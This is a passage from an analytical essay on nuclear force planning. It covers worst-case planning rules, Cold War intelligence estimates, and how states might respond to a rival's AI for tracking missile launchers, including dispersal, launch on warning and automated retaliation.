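Minimax regret is a milder rule that picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse the chosen option turns out than the best option would have. If A can destroy only 30 percent, a planner who bought 200 launchers has a regret of 171 launchers, because 29 would have been enough. If A can destroy 90 percent, a planner who bought 29 has a regret of L minus the 171 launchers saved.

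| Rule | Treats the bad case as | Buys 200 launchers if L is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10 percent likely | 1,710 launchers |
| Minimax regret | as likely as not | 342 launchers |
| Minimax | certain | 171 launchers |

If the analyst cuts the chance of the bad case from 10 percent to 1 percent, the threshold under expected value rises to 17,100 launchers, while the other two thresholds stay the same. Their insensitivity to probability is a serious defect if her percentages are reliable, but it may be an advantage if nobody trusts them.

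An expected-value calculation can also favor the worst-case force, because losing a nuclear war would be so damaging, but the result depends on how likely A is to exploit a shortfall. If the chance is 1 percent, the larger force is justified only if the loss would exceed the price of 171,000 launchers, or about $8.6 trillion at $50 million each. A nuclear defeat could easily cost a large country more than that. If the chance is one in a thousand, the threshold is $86 trillion, and the case for the larger force is much less clear. Nobody knows which of these probabilities is closer to the truth.

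Worst-case planning is reasonable when having too few weapons is far worse than having too many, and when the rival will not react. The first condition often holds for nuclear weapons, but rivals usually do react, and this is the main weakness of the approach.

In the example, a 10 percent chance of the bad case and a 1 percent chance that A would exploit it give a combined risk of one in a thousand. The 171 extra launchers remove only that risk. If A's reaction to them raises the chance of an equally terrible war by more than one in a thousand, buying them makes B less safe.

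A could react by building more weapons. At three weapons per launcher, it needs 87 to threaten 29 launchers and 600 to threaten 200. If it builds 600, its missile stock no longer limits how many of B's launchers it could destroy, and B's fear of losing 180 of them becomes more realistic.

### Possibility and probability

Political scientists disagree about whether governments think in probabilities when their survival is at stake. In *Dueling Realisms*, Brooks (1997) used this disagreement to divide realism, the school of thought in which self-interested states compete for security, into two branches. In neorealism, which Kenneth Waltz founded, states respond to the mere possibility of conflict, while in what Brooks calls postclassical realism they act on how probable an attack is. Posen's advice to assume the worst because it is possible belongs with neorealism.

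Neorealists give three reasons for planning against possible threats rather than probable ones. War can destroy a state. No state can be certain of a rival's intentions, which may change. And a state can count only on its own defences for protection. Brooks replies that these reasons don't force a rational state to plan for the worst, and that neorealists assume it will. He argues that this assumption accounts for most of what Waltz's theory explains, and that the lack of any authority above states accounts for much less.

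The two branches also differ on what a state will give up for safety. A state that plans by possibility will always put its near-term military security ahead of its economy. One that plans by probability may accept a small military risk for a large economic gain, which can leave it more to spend on weapons later. Brooks says that Britain in the mid-1930s, the Soviet Union in the late 1980s and Ukraine in the 1990s all put their economies ahead of maximum military security. These cases suggest that states don't always plan by possibility, although Britain's choice does little to recommend planning by probability.

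Brooks compares neorealist states to players of minimax. He also suggests that their behavior may fit prospect theory, a psychological account of how people handle risk. In this account, people exaggerate rare and dramatic dangers, and they will pay far more to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10 percent to zero than from 20 percent to 10. For B's leaders, buying 200 launchers is that kind of bargain, so they might well choose it even without minimax reasoning.

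A planner who works with probabilities would still respond to A's AI. Brooks lists technology, including reconnaissance, among the things that make conflict more or less likely. But the response would be proportional to what the analyst thought A could probably do, and the analyst could reduce it by finding better evidence.

### The missile gap

Brooks leaves open which description of states is more accurate, but American records from the Cold War allow a partial test. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff describes how US intelligence analysts hedged their estimates towards the most plausible worst case. They thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. The launcher example weighs the two errors in the same way, and it also assumes that the rival will not react. Garthoff found that almost no one at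 the time recognized that Soviet forces might depend partly on what the United States did.

The most famous result was the "missile gap". The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 ICBMs deployed by mid-1961, when they actually had four.

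The estimates came down before the truth emerged, but slowly. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives a forecast from February 1960 of 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. The agencies also disagreed. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Air Force had expected 200 by that date, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50, which was still more than ten times the actual number.

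The analysts knew a good deal about the missile itself, because they could monitor its test flights, but very little about how many the Soviets were deploying. A draft briefing note from February 1961 called the evidence on deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and said that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers at all. They gave numbers because the missile was so important and defence planners needed something to plan with.

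They also decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was none. This was logically correct, since their cameras and radars could not cover most of the country, but it meant that finding nothing could hardly reassure them. When the Soviets paused missile tests for a long time in 1958 and 1959, the Air Force concluded that the missile had no problems and that deployment was under way. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly suspected technical trouble. An analyst in B who sees no sign that A's software can find launchers could reason just as the Air Force did.

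Satellite photographs ended most of the argument. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. They concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the cumbersome early missiles and wait for a better model. The Air Force still put the number at about 50. Photographs can show that an expected missile base is missing, but they can't show that software is.

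The missile gap is good evidence of worst-case thinking, but it is hard to tell how much of the exaggeration came from fear and how much from a service's interest in reporting a larger threat. The Air Force nearly always had the highest figures, and Garthoff notes that the CIA had less institutional interest in the answer than the armed services did.

The analysts also made large errors in the opposite direction. In early 1960 they thought the Soviets would stop at about 250 launchers for medium-range and intermediate-range missiles, which threatened Europe and Asia, but the number reached 709. Garthoff says they made this error because they failed to see why Moscow cared so much about nearby enemies. They would not have made it if they had assumed the worst about all Soviet missiles, as they did about those that could hit the United States.

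### The greater-than-expected threat

In the 1960s, American planners made worst-case planning a regular part of budgeting. They tested the planned forces first against the Soviet forces they expected, and then against a "greater-than-expected threat", which some documents called "higher-than-expected". *Recommended FY67-71 SRF*, a budget memorandum on strategic forces, had a section on this greater threat. The next year, McNamara explained the term in detail in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*.

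In the worst case he described, which he called "unlikely, but possible in the early 1970's", the Soviets would build a large missile defence and put six accurate warheads on each of their heaviest missiles. By 1973 they would have 150 of these missiles, carrying 900 warheads. He had seen no sign of a Soviet programme for multiple warheads that could each strike a different target, but warned that one might not be detectable until about three years before deployment. To hedge against this, he recommended new Poseidon missiles for 31 submarines and devices to help American warheads get through Soviet defences.

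This caution had a limit. McNamara wrote that more extreme threats were possible, but so unlikely, given Soviet technology and the cost to Moscow, that they justified no further action. He kept several other options open, including ten more submarines and a defence for the Minuteman missile silos, without committing to buy them. In the 1967 speech, he said that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case". The word "plausible" meant that somebody still had to judge which threats were too unlikely to count.

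The memorandum also contains a real example of the formula. McNamara compared the ten-year cost of Minuteman missiles in fixed silos with that of Polaris missiles on submarines. Minuteman cost $6.2 million per thousand pounds of payload on alert and in working order. The cost rose to $6.9 million per thousand pounds that survived a light Soviet attack, and to $62 million per thousand pounds that survived a heavy one. Censors removed the share of missiles that each attack would destroy, but it can be calculated from the costs. Dividing 6.2 by 6.9 and by 62 gives surviving shares of about 90 and 10 percent, so q was about 10 percent in the light attack and 90 percent in the heavy one.

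Polaris cost $31.8 million per thousand pounds in both cases. By the same formula, Minuteman was the better buy unless the Soviets could destroy more than about 80 percent of the missiles. McNamara's choice between the two therefore depended on a judgment about the most pessimistic estimates in the range.

His reasons for ignoring extreme threats would help B less. He estimated that his worst case would cost the Soviets about $30 billion over five years and raise their spending on strategic forces by about 40 percent. He could also expect some warning. An improvement to A's software might cost very little and give no warning. B's planners can still use cost and warning time to limit their estimates of A's satellites and missiles, which is another reason to count these separately from software.

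McNamara also thought that an American missile defence would almost surely lead the Soviets to add offensive weapons. He assumed that they could restore their deterrent with 200 mobile missiles if the United States built a package of defences costing about $10 billion, and with 650 if the package cost about $20 billion. In each case, the missiles would cost about as much as the defences. He rejected a Joint Chiefs of Staff proposal to deploy the missile defence, partly because he was uncertain how the Soviets would respond.

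McNamara worried less about Soviet reactions to American offensive forces. If these forces pushed the Soviets into protecting their missiles, he reasoned, Moscow would have less money for weapons that threatened the United States. So a rival's reaction need not make the first state less safe. But this reasoning holds only if the rival's budget stays about the same, and McNamara acknowledged that the Soviets could spend more.

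Another 90 percent case arose in the late 1970s, in the American debate over the "window of vulnerability". According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), participants often assumed that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of US ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of their 1,400. Anyone who applied the formula to ICBMs alone would have concluded that the United States needed ten times as many as had to survive. But American submarines and bombers could still have destroyed more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy. R has to cover the whole force, or planners will mistake a serious problem with one type of weapon for the end of deterrence.

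### Wohlstetter's study and its critics

In 1974, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter published a study that seemed to contradict the usual account of exaggerated threats. He compared US forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviets later built and found that the forecasts had usually underestimated Soviet missile deployments. If so, it was hard to argue that American overestimates had driven the arms race in those years.

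Garthoff's account of the intelligence estimates is independent of Wohlstetter's study and supports it on ICBMs. The table combines Garthoff's account with the February 1960 forecast from the CIA history.

| Forecast made | Date forecast | ICBM launchers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| October 1963 | mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
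| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The later forecasts were accurate for the next year or two and then increasingly too low. In 1964, even the Air Force's dissenting figure of 600 to 900 was much too low. The analysts were estimating what the Soviets would probably want, and Garthoff explains that they wrongly assumed this was only a satisfactory deterrent. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* adds that the board responsible for the estimates did not believe Moscow could realistically hope for decisive superiority.

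Wohlstetter's critics can reply that the result depends on the starting date. A study that began in 1957 would include the missile gap, and one that began in 1955 would also include the "bomber gap", when analysts projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The Soviets never fielded more than 150, apart from about 50 that served as tankers. The table supports this reply but not the claim that Americans always exaggerated.

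A stronger reply is that planners can base a force requirement on a larger threat than the one intelligence forecasts. McNamara's memorandum used higher figures for Soviet ICBMs than the latest intelligence estimate, then tested American forces against a threat well beyond those figures. Forecasts could therefore be too low while the planning was still worst-case. Offensive launchers were also only part of the threat. In the late 1960s, intelligence estimates raised the possibility of up to 7,000 Soviet missile-defence launchers, and the new American submarine missiles were partly a hedge against such a system. The Soviets then agreed to a treaty whose 1974 protocol limited them to 100 of these launchers.

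The Soviet build-up might also have been a reaction to American forces, in which case the low forecasts would be consistent with a spiral. Analysts who expected Moscow to stop at a modest deterrent may have underestimated how threatening 1,000 Minuteman missiles looked to the Soviets. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, rejects this kind of explanation, arguing that critics of US weapons programmes have blamed them for rivals' build-ups since the early 1960s and that the charge survives because few people know the history. But the low forecasts cannot settle why the Soviets built up their forces, since they show only what Americans expected.

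In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but thought people had some reason to use it. Each superpower regarded the other as its main enemy and followed the other's weapons programmes with almost desperate attention.

As the Soviet force outgrew one low forecast after another, Garthoff writes, American officials grew more worried about Moscow's intentions and about the safety of their own Minuteman missiles. He traces the alarm over the window of vulnerability partly to those forecasts. A government recently surprised by a rival's progress may be quicker to plan for the worst the next time, and AI progress has often surprised forecasters.

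## Choosing between more weapons, dispersal and faster launch

B's planners have asked for between 29 and 200 launchers. B could instead hide the launchers it has, buy a different kind of weapon, fire sooner, or arrange for others to fire if its leaders are dead. These choices guard against different parts of an attack, and at least one of them could easily put B in more danger than A's software does.

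### More weapons

The 171 extra launchers in the worst-case plan would cost about $8.6 billion at $50 million each. They would help B even if A's software is excellent. But A would see them arrive and could not tell whether B had bought them as insurance or for an attack.

B could save money by putting several warheads on each missile. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pakistan has developed such warheads for its medium-range missiles, partly to get past Indian missile defences that use AI. With four warheads on each of 29 launchers, B would have about 12 warheads left on a bad day instead of three. But they would be on only three trucks, and each truck would be a better target because A could destroy four warheads by finding it.

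B could also build silos. A knows where silos are from the time construction starts, so better detection software would help A very little. If A has to aim two warheads at each silo, 100 silos would use up 200 warheads, and B can compare that number with A's arsenal without knowing anything about A's software. B could even leave most of the silos empty, and A would still have to attack them all. But silos can't move, so if A has enough accurate warheads, B's leaders may feel that they have to fire before those warheads land. A state that buys silos to escape tracking may therefore end up relying on launch on warning.

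Rivals can follow this kind of construction closely. *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) reports that analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organisation, studied a June 2026 image of a silo at Uzhur in Siberia. They saw an empty loading vehicle with its platform raised, a red cover like those that protect missile sections in transport, and a crane of the type crews have used to install payloads. The missile itself was not visible, but they concluded from this equipment that Russia may have loaded its new Sarmat missile.

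### Dispersal, concealment and decoys

B might not need to build more launchers. Suppose it owns 100 and keeps them all in garrison, where a surprise attack on a few bases could destroy nearly all of them. If B instead keeps 30 on the road at all times and A can find 30 percent of those, 21 survive, one more than the 20 B wants. If A can find 90 percent, only three survive. Dispersal therefore protects B well against a surprise attack, but if A has software that is good at finding launchers, B also needs netting, decoys and unpredictable routes.

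The main drawbacks of keeping launchers on patrol are that it uses up fuel and spare parts and tires crews. If a launcher needs two weeks at its base for every week on patrol, a force of 100 can keep about 33 on the road at once, so a permanent patrol of 30 would be close to the limit.

Dispersal puts nuclear warheads on public roads for years, where trucks crash, radios fail and thieves may try to steal the warheads. Crews on patrol are of little use unless their missiles are ready to fire. Su and colleagues note that India now seals its Agni missiles in canisters, which lets crews keep the warheads fitted. Some analysts see this as a step towards launch on warning, although India's policy is never to use nuclear weapons first.

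A would see the empty garages in satellite images. Patrols that run every week soon become routine, but if B keeps its launchers at home to save money and sends out 70 of them in a crisis, A will see something that looks very much like preparation for a launch.

Decoys attract less attention, but they can distort A's estimates. If A can't tell 100 decoys from 100 launchers, its own worst-case planners may assume B has 200 launchers.

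### A second kind of force

In the example, there is a 10 percent chance that A's software would expose 90 percent of B's launchers, whether B has 29 of them or 58. Suppose B instead buys 29 launchers and 29 weapons of a different kind, such as missiles on submarines, and the second force has its own, independent 10 percent chance of losing 90 percent of its weapons. If A defeats only one force, B has about three weapons left from that one and 20 from the other. B falls below 20 weapons only if A defeats both forces, which has a 1 percent chance.

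| B's force | Cost at $50 million each | Chance that fewer than 20 survive |
|---|---|---|
| 29 launchers | $1.5 billion | 10% |
| 58 launchers | $2.9 billion | 10% |
| 29 launchers and 29 of another kind | $2.9 billion | 1% |
| 200 launchers | $10 billion | 0% |

Doubling the number of launchers does not reduce the risk by this measure, while spending the same money on a second kind of weapon cuts it to a tenth. The second kind would probably cost more, but the mixed force would stay cheaper than 200 launchers until each new weapon cost nearly six times as much as a launcher. Payload on a submarine cost about five times as much as payload in a silo, according to McNamara's figures from the 1960s.

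The risk is 1 percent only if the two dangers are independent, and they may not be. Software that recognises trucks in photographs doesn't find submarines, but a rival that is good at finding trucks may well be good at finding submarines too. If A had a 50 percent chance of defeating the submarines whenever it could defeat the launchers, the risk would be 5 percent. Both forces also take orders from the same leaders, perhaps over the same cables, so an attack on B's command could disable them together.

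The clearest published case for building a new weapon because of AI follows this reasoning. Su and colleagues describe a May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which argued that the United States should build road-mobile missiles because AI and advanced sensors might expose its submarines. This is a single report, not a government decision. The same case for variety could lead a state that trusts its road-mobile missiles least to build submarines instead.

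A new kind of force takes decades to design, build and staff, so A will certainly notice it. But A may misunderstand a weapon it has never faced. Geist and Lohn warned that such unfamiliar arrangements might be less stable than those of the Cold War.

### Launch on warning

If B's missiles leave before A's warheads land, A's ability to find them hardly matters, because A will destroy only empty trucks and silos. Launching faster also costs relatively little for a state that already has the radars and satellites to see an attack coming. Although A can watch B build the radars, it can't see B's orders to its officers about when to fire, which B could change overnight.

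B gives up time. In the earlier example, A's missiles take ten minutes to arrive. If B needs two minutes to confirm an attack and three to launch its own missiles, its leaders have five minutes to decide. Faster software could give them another minute, and Horowitz counts this extra time among the ways AI might make war less likely. Some states have far less time. When India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani targets in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

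The main danger is a false alarm. Say that B's warning system produces one serious false alarm a year, and that each has a chance p of ending in a launch. The chance of at least one mistaken launch in n alarms is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The risk over 30 years is about 3 percent if p is 1 in 1,000 and about 26 percent if p is 1 in 100. The table also includes a warning system whose software halves the number of alarms.

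| Serious false alarms | Chance that one ends in launch | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| One a year | 1 in 100 | 26% |
| One every two years | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |
| One every two years | 1 in 100 | 14% |

Better software reduces the risk only if people remain as sceptical of alarms as before. During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction. If AI halved the number of false alarms but made officers ten times as likely to believe the remaining ones, the risk would rise from 3 percent to 14 percent.

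Fear of a rival's AI would also raise p, even if the sensors stayed the same. Suppose B's leaders think A would attack about once in 1,000 years. With one false alarm a year, they should expect about one alarm in 1,000 to be real. Now suppose that a crisis begins, they believe A has a working tracker, and they put the chance of an attack that year at one in ten. They should then expect one alarm in 11 to be real, and they will find it much harder to wait. If the chance of a mistaken launch were 1 in 20 in that year and 1 in 1,000 in each of the other 29, the total would be about 8 percent, with most of it from the crisis year.

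The planners in the earlier example put the chance that A both could and would exploit a shortfall at one in a thousand. Launch on warning might remove that risk, but by these figures it would add a 3 percent risk of launching on a false alarm, which is 30 times as large. To reduce its total risk, B would need a warning system in which fewer than about one in 30,000 false alarms led to launch, or a rival about 30 times as likely to attack. All of these numbers are invented, but a government would still need to trust its sensors a great deal, or its rival's restraint very little, to reach the opposite result.

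Governments may nevertheless worry more about missing an attack than about false alarms. Su and colleagues expect fear of "false negatives", in which a warning system misses a stealthy or conventional strike, to push states to use AI more widely and sooner. Making the system more sensitive is the obvious remedy, but it produces more false alarms.

### Delegated and automatic retaliation

A might attack B's leaders or their communications instead of its launchers. B could guard against this by allowing officers in the field to fire if they lose contact with the capital, or by building a machine that fires without anyone's approval. Neither measure would protect the launchers themselves. If A has destroyed 26 out of 29, automatic retaliation only makes it more certain that the last three will fire.

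Delegation could, however, reduce the pressure to launch on warning, because leaders who know the order will go out even if they die can wait for proof of an attack. Such a system also costs far less than a new fleet of submarines.

But B's leaders also lose control. An officer may panic or disobey, and a machine may misread its sensors or be hacked. A fully automatic system would have no Petrov to doubt the alarm. Horowitz also points out that a state might delegate authority, or move to launch on warning, because it fears that AI will make it lose a conventional war before it can react. AI could then change a state's nuclear posture even if it were never used in nuclear forces.

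A probably wouldn't notice B's automatic system unless B announced it, and a secret system can't deter anybody. But A would have good reason to doubt the announcement. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) observe in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that no state is likely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it, and that a state can bluff to get the benefit without the risk.

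### Experiments on automated threats

Automation might also make a threat more believable. A leader may hesitate to start a nuclear war that would destroy his own country, but a computer will follow its instructions regardless. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain.

In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected NATO's intervention, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia partly because of its history of nuclear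 threats. It is also the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that has made no public commitment to keep humans in control.

The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public. Those who read about the automated system rated the chance that Russia would carry out its threat about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did, and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. They were also less willing to defy the threat, with 20 percent strongly opposed to military action compared with about 11 percent of the other group.

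In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people. They removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin, since a real system might have an override. Participants again found the automated threat more credible. Its effect on their willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

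The third experiment, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament. Because the group was small, each member considered both threats, in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support military action when the threat was automated. They did not find the automated threat more credible, putting the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon at about 39 percent in both cases, and they saw no greater risk of an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a computer, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from such an unusual threat.

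So automation appears to give a threat a modest advantage, though it is unclear why. This has limited relevance to B, which only wants to retaliate after a nuclear attack. That threat is fairly believable without automation, which adds more to threats that people would otherwise dismiss, such as a threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia. The participants were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system, so the results probably overstate what a government would gain from an announcement alone.

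Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make the public feel more threatened and to increase support for military spending, but it did neither in the first experiment. This is weak evidence against a spiral, because both groups had just read an explicit nuclear threat, so their fear was already high and could not rise much further. We can learn almost nothing from the result about how people would react if a rival automated its forces in peacetime.

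### Poseidon, Sarmat and Perimeter

Governments rarely explain in full why they buy a weapon, and military AI has improved at the same time as missile defences and precise conventional weapons. The timing of a state's decision and the threat the weapon would counter help to show which of these developments the state was responding to.

Russia's Status-6 undersea drone, now called Poseidon, was the early example in the first section. Its timing does not suggest a reaction to machine learning. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that construction of the Khabarovsk, a submarine designed to carry Poseidon, began in July 2014. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known project for searching drone video with machine learning, began in 2017.

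American missile defence also explains Poseidon better than American AI does. An undersea drone passes beneath defences that can only stop missiles, and when Putin presented Poseidon in March 2018, he described his new weapons as an answer to American missile defence. Russia may also have feared losing its land-based launchers, since a weapon at sea would survive their loss. Geist and Lohn do not show that American AI was the deciding factor. The drone itself needs AI because nobody can steer it by radio underwater.

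Geist and Lohn estimated that the Russian underwater drone might travel at about 100 km/h, so it would take just over four days to cover its reported range of 10,000 km. That would make it nearly useless for a surprise attack from Russian waters but well suited to retaliation, and Russia could believe that it no longer had to launch in a hurry. Western observers who saw the drone as a doomsday weapon were thinking of a cobalt bomb, which spreads lasting radiation. Horowitz has a different worry, that Russia might leave the drones near the American coast for years and so be able to strike quickly.

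The programme has moved slowly. The Khabarovsk, which can reportedly carry six of the drones, was due in service in 2020 but first put to sea in August 2026. Putin announced in October 2025 that a test had started the drone's nuclear reactor underwater for the first time. The submarine is now in trials, twelve years after construction began, so a state that fears sudden progress in a rival's software cannot count on fielding a new weapon of this kind in time.

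Sarmat, the missile in the Uzhur silo, is a better candidate for a reaction to tracking technology. Around 2000, Russia planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones, but it then decided to build a new large missile with multiple warheads. Geist and Lohn think Russian leaders had begun to worry that the mobile missiles would not survive, and had decided to launch during an attack instead of waiting it out. The plan also included an active defence called Mozyr, meant to make incoming warheads explode a short distance from the silo.

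If Geist and Lohn are right, Russia doubted that it could hide its mobile launchers, so it bought a heavy missile that it cannot hide and moved towards faster launch. That would be close to the chain of events that pessimists fear. But Geist and Lohn infer the motive from what Russia did, and Russia had other reasons to want a heavy missile. Such a missile can carry many warheads and decoys to overwhelm a missile defence, and Russia needed to replace its ageing Soviet ones. Russia has also kept its mobile launchers, which would be odd if its leaders believed that the United States could soon find them all.

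Sarmat has had two successful tests, in 2022 and May 2026, and several failures. After the second success, Putin promised that Russia would deploy it by the end of 2026, according to *【2026年末までに「サルマト」が配備される＝プーチン大統領】* (2026) from Sputnik 日本, the Japanese service of a Russian state news outlet.

The Soviet Union built the much older Perimeter system near the end of the Cold War because it feared an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. Once someone switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the link to the leadership still worked. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Rockets could then radio the launch order to forces elsewhere in the country.

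Experts disagree about how the Perimeter system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. According to Geist and Lohn, Russian media say that it still exists and uses some kind of AI. But its designers used fixed rules, and they feared American missiles rather than American software. Perimeter is good evidence that a state will automate part of its command when it fears losing its ability to strike back. The design also showed some restraint, since an officer still had to make the decision.

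In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that fear of falling behind in AI is intensifying the security dilemma, and that Russia's distinctive ideas about deterrence will make misunderstandings more likely. Her analysis is conceptual, and she makes no empirical claim about AI in Russia's nuclear decision-making. Together, the Russian cases give fair support to the claim that fear of losing the ability to launch a second strike changes weapons and launch plans, but none shows that Russia would have chosen differently without AI.

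### China's build-up

China has roughly 600 warheads and is on course for about 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. In 2021, outside analysts using satellite images found about 300 new silos under construction in the country's northern deserts. American officials have cited these silos as evidence that China may be moving to launch on warning. Su and colleagues describe a growing network of early-warning satellites and of radars that can detect stealth aircraft or objects beyond the horizon.

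Some evidence from China supports this. In May 2020, Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, wrote that China could retaliate "before the enemy's nuclear weapons land" and that its reaction time was "within a few minutes". He was no longer in office and may have wanted to impress foreign readers. China's official policy is still not to use nuclear weapons first, although a state could reconcile that promise with firing at the first sign of an attack.

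Chinese experts were worried about AI before the silos appeared. In 2018, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University wrote that China and Russia were increasingly concerned about technology for tracking mobile launchers, which would threaten their ability to retaliate once the technology matured. Given this timing, AI could have been a cause. Silos and faster launch would also make sense against a rival that can find mobile launchers.

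The silos would also suit several other motives. A government that feared American missile defence would want more warheads to get through it, and one that wanted equality with the United States, or more leverage over Taiwan, would want a larger arsenal in any case. Fear of precise conventional weapons explains the silos less well, because silos are easy to target. Geist and Lohn thought that AI might help such weapons destroy hardened silos. A government that took this danger seriously would either avoid silos or plan to launch the missiles in them quickly.

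President Trump announced Golden Dome, his large missile-defence programme, in January 2025, so it can't explain the silos China was already building in 2021. Earlier American missile defences could, and Golden Dome might affect how many more warheads China builds. Perry World House finds that China's motives for the expansion remain uncertain after the country's missile test in the Pacific in July 2026.

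A growing arsenal does not by itself show that a country fears AI. In March 2026, President Macron announced a plan to enlarge France's arsenal and linked the increase to the security of other European countries. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, had expired the month before.

Su and colleagues write that emerging technologies such as AI are driving much of the modernisation under way in nearly all nuclear-armed states. Yet when they discuss early warning and launch on warning, they say that AI has "not yet been directly associated with these efforts". The second statement fits the Chinese evidence better. Chinese strategists probably worried about AI, among other things, but no public evidence shows that China would have dug fewer silos without it.

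### Confidence and risk

Horowitz hypothesizes that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to risk using AI in ways that could escalate a conflict at machine speed. Such a state has less need of the extra speed and endurance AI offers, and more to lose if the software fails.

Horowitz contrasts Russia with the United States. Russia sees itself as weaker in conventional forces and has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. American officials have been much less enthusiastic. In 2016, General Robin Rand, who then led the command responsible for American nuclear bombers, said that he wanted a crew on the new B-21, partly because of its nuclear mission. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to automate than states with safer forces.

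Several other explanations predict much the same pattern, and Horowitz discusses some of them. Autocrats may like automation because they don't trust their soldiers, and Russia and North Korea are autocracies as well as states that feel vulnerable. Governments also differ in how likely they think accidents are. A confident state might also automate anyway during a wave of hype. Horowitz calls his hypothesis an empirical question for the years ahead.

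A state with a secure force that let software make launch decisions or took people out of its warning system would be evidence against the hypothesis. So would an insecure state that had the necessary technology for years and declined to use it. Britain and France could help separate the effect of confidence in their forces from that of regime type, because they are democracies with small forces that depend heavily on submarines. A House of Lords committee has acknowledged that AI might threaten second-strike forces. If Britain lost faith in its submarines and still kept AI away from launch decisions, the hypothesis would look weaker and regime type would look more important.

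Researchers could test Horowitz's hypothesis as China's arsenal grows. If China's leaders feel safer with 1,500 warheads than with 600, the hypothesis predicts that they will take fewer risks with AI, while an explanation based on autocracy predicts no such change. But researchers would have to use patrols, exercises or officials' statements to judge how safe the leaders feel. If they inferred it from China's use of AI, they could explain any result by saying that Beijing felt more or less secure than they had thought.

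The Soviet case also shows that a large arsenal does not always make a state confident that it can retaliate. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it built Perimeter, but its leaders still feared they would be killed before they could order a launch.

Horowitz suggests that larger arsenals or more sophisticated launch vehicles might reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI, a trade-off that could complicate arms control. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise recommend strengthening second-strike forces as the surest protection against automated threats. If so, State A might be safer facing 200 launchers under firm human control than 29 that fire at the first alarm, even though the larger force looks far more threatening in satellite images.

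## Judging how the rival will read the response

B's planners know that they ordered 200 launchers because they were afraid, but A's analysts see only the launchers and have to guess the reason. By the analysts' count, B could deter an attack with 29, so they wonder what the other 171 are for. They also know how often A's software mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher, so B's fear of the software may look to them like a pretext.

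Jervis found similar reasoning at the London naval conference of 1930. Japan wanted 70 percent as many heavy cruisers as the United States, and the Americans insisted on 60. A Japanese spokesman said that the lower ratio would make an American attack possible, so insisting on it suggested that America wanted to keep that option. Jervis warns that such inferences are often wrong because states underestimate how much they menace others. A state that wrongly infers hostile intent expects aggression and arms with less restraint.

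### Jervis's four cases

Jervis sorted his four cases by whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether observers can tell them apart. With nuclear weapons, the usual meanings of offensive and defensive are nearly reversed. A missile that can only destroy cities in retaliation counts as defensive, while a shield over a state's own cities counts as offensive because the state could then attack without fearing retaliation.

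| Advantage | Can observers tell them apart? | Jervis's nuclear example | Where AI fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No | Vulnerable missiles aimed at each other | Tracking on land, if it works very well |
| Defence | No | Well-protected land missiles | Tracking on land today; most command software |
| Attack | Yes | Submarines that the rival can hunt effectively | Tracking in the open ocean, if it works |
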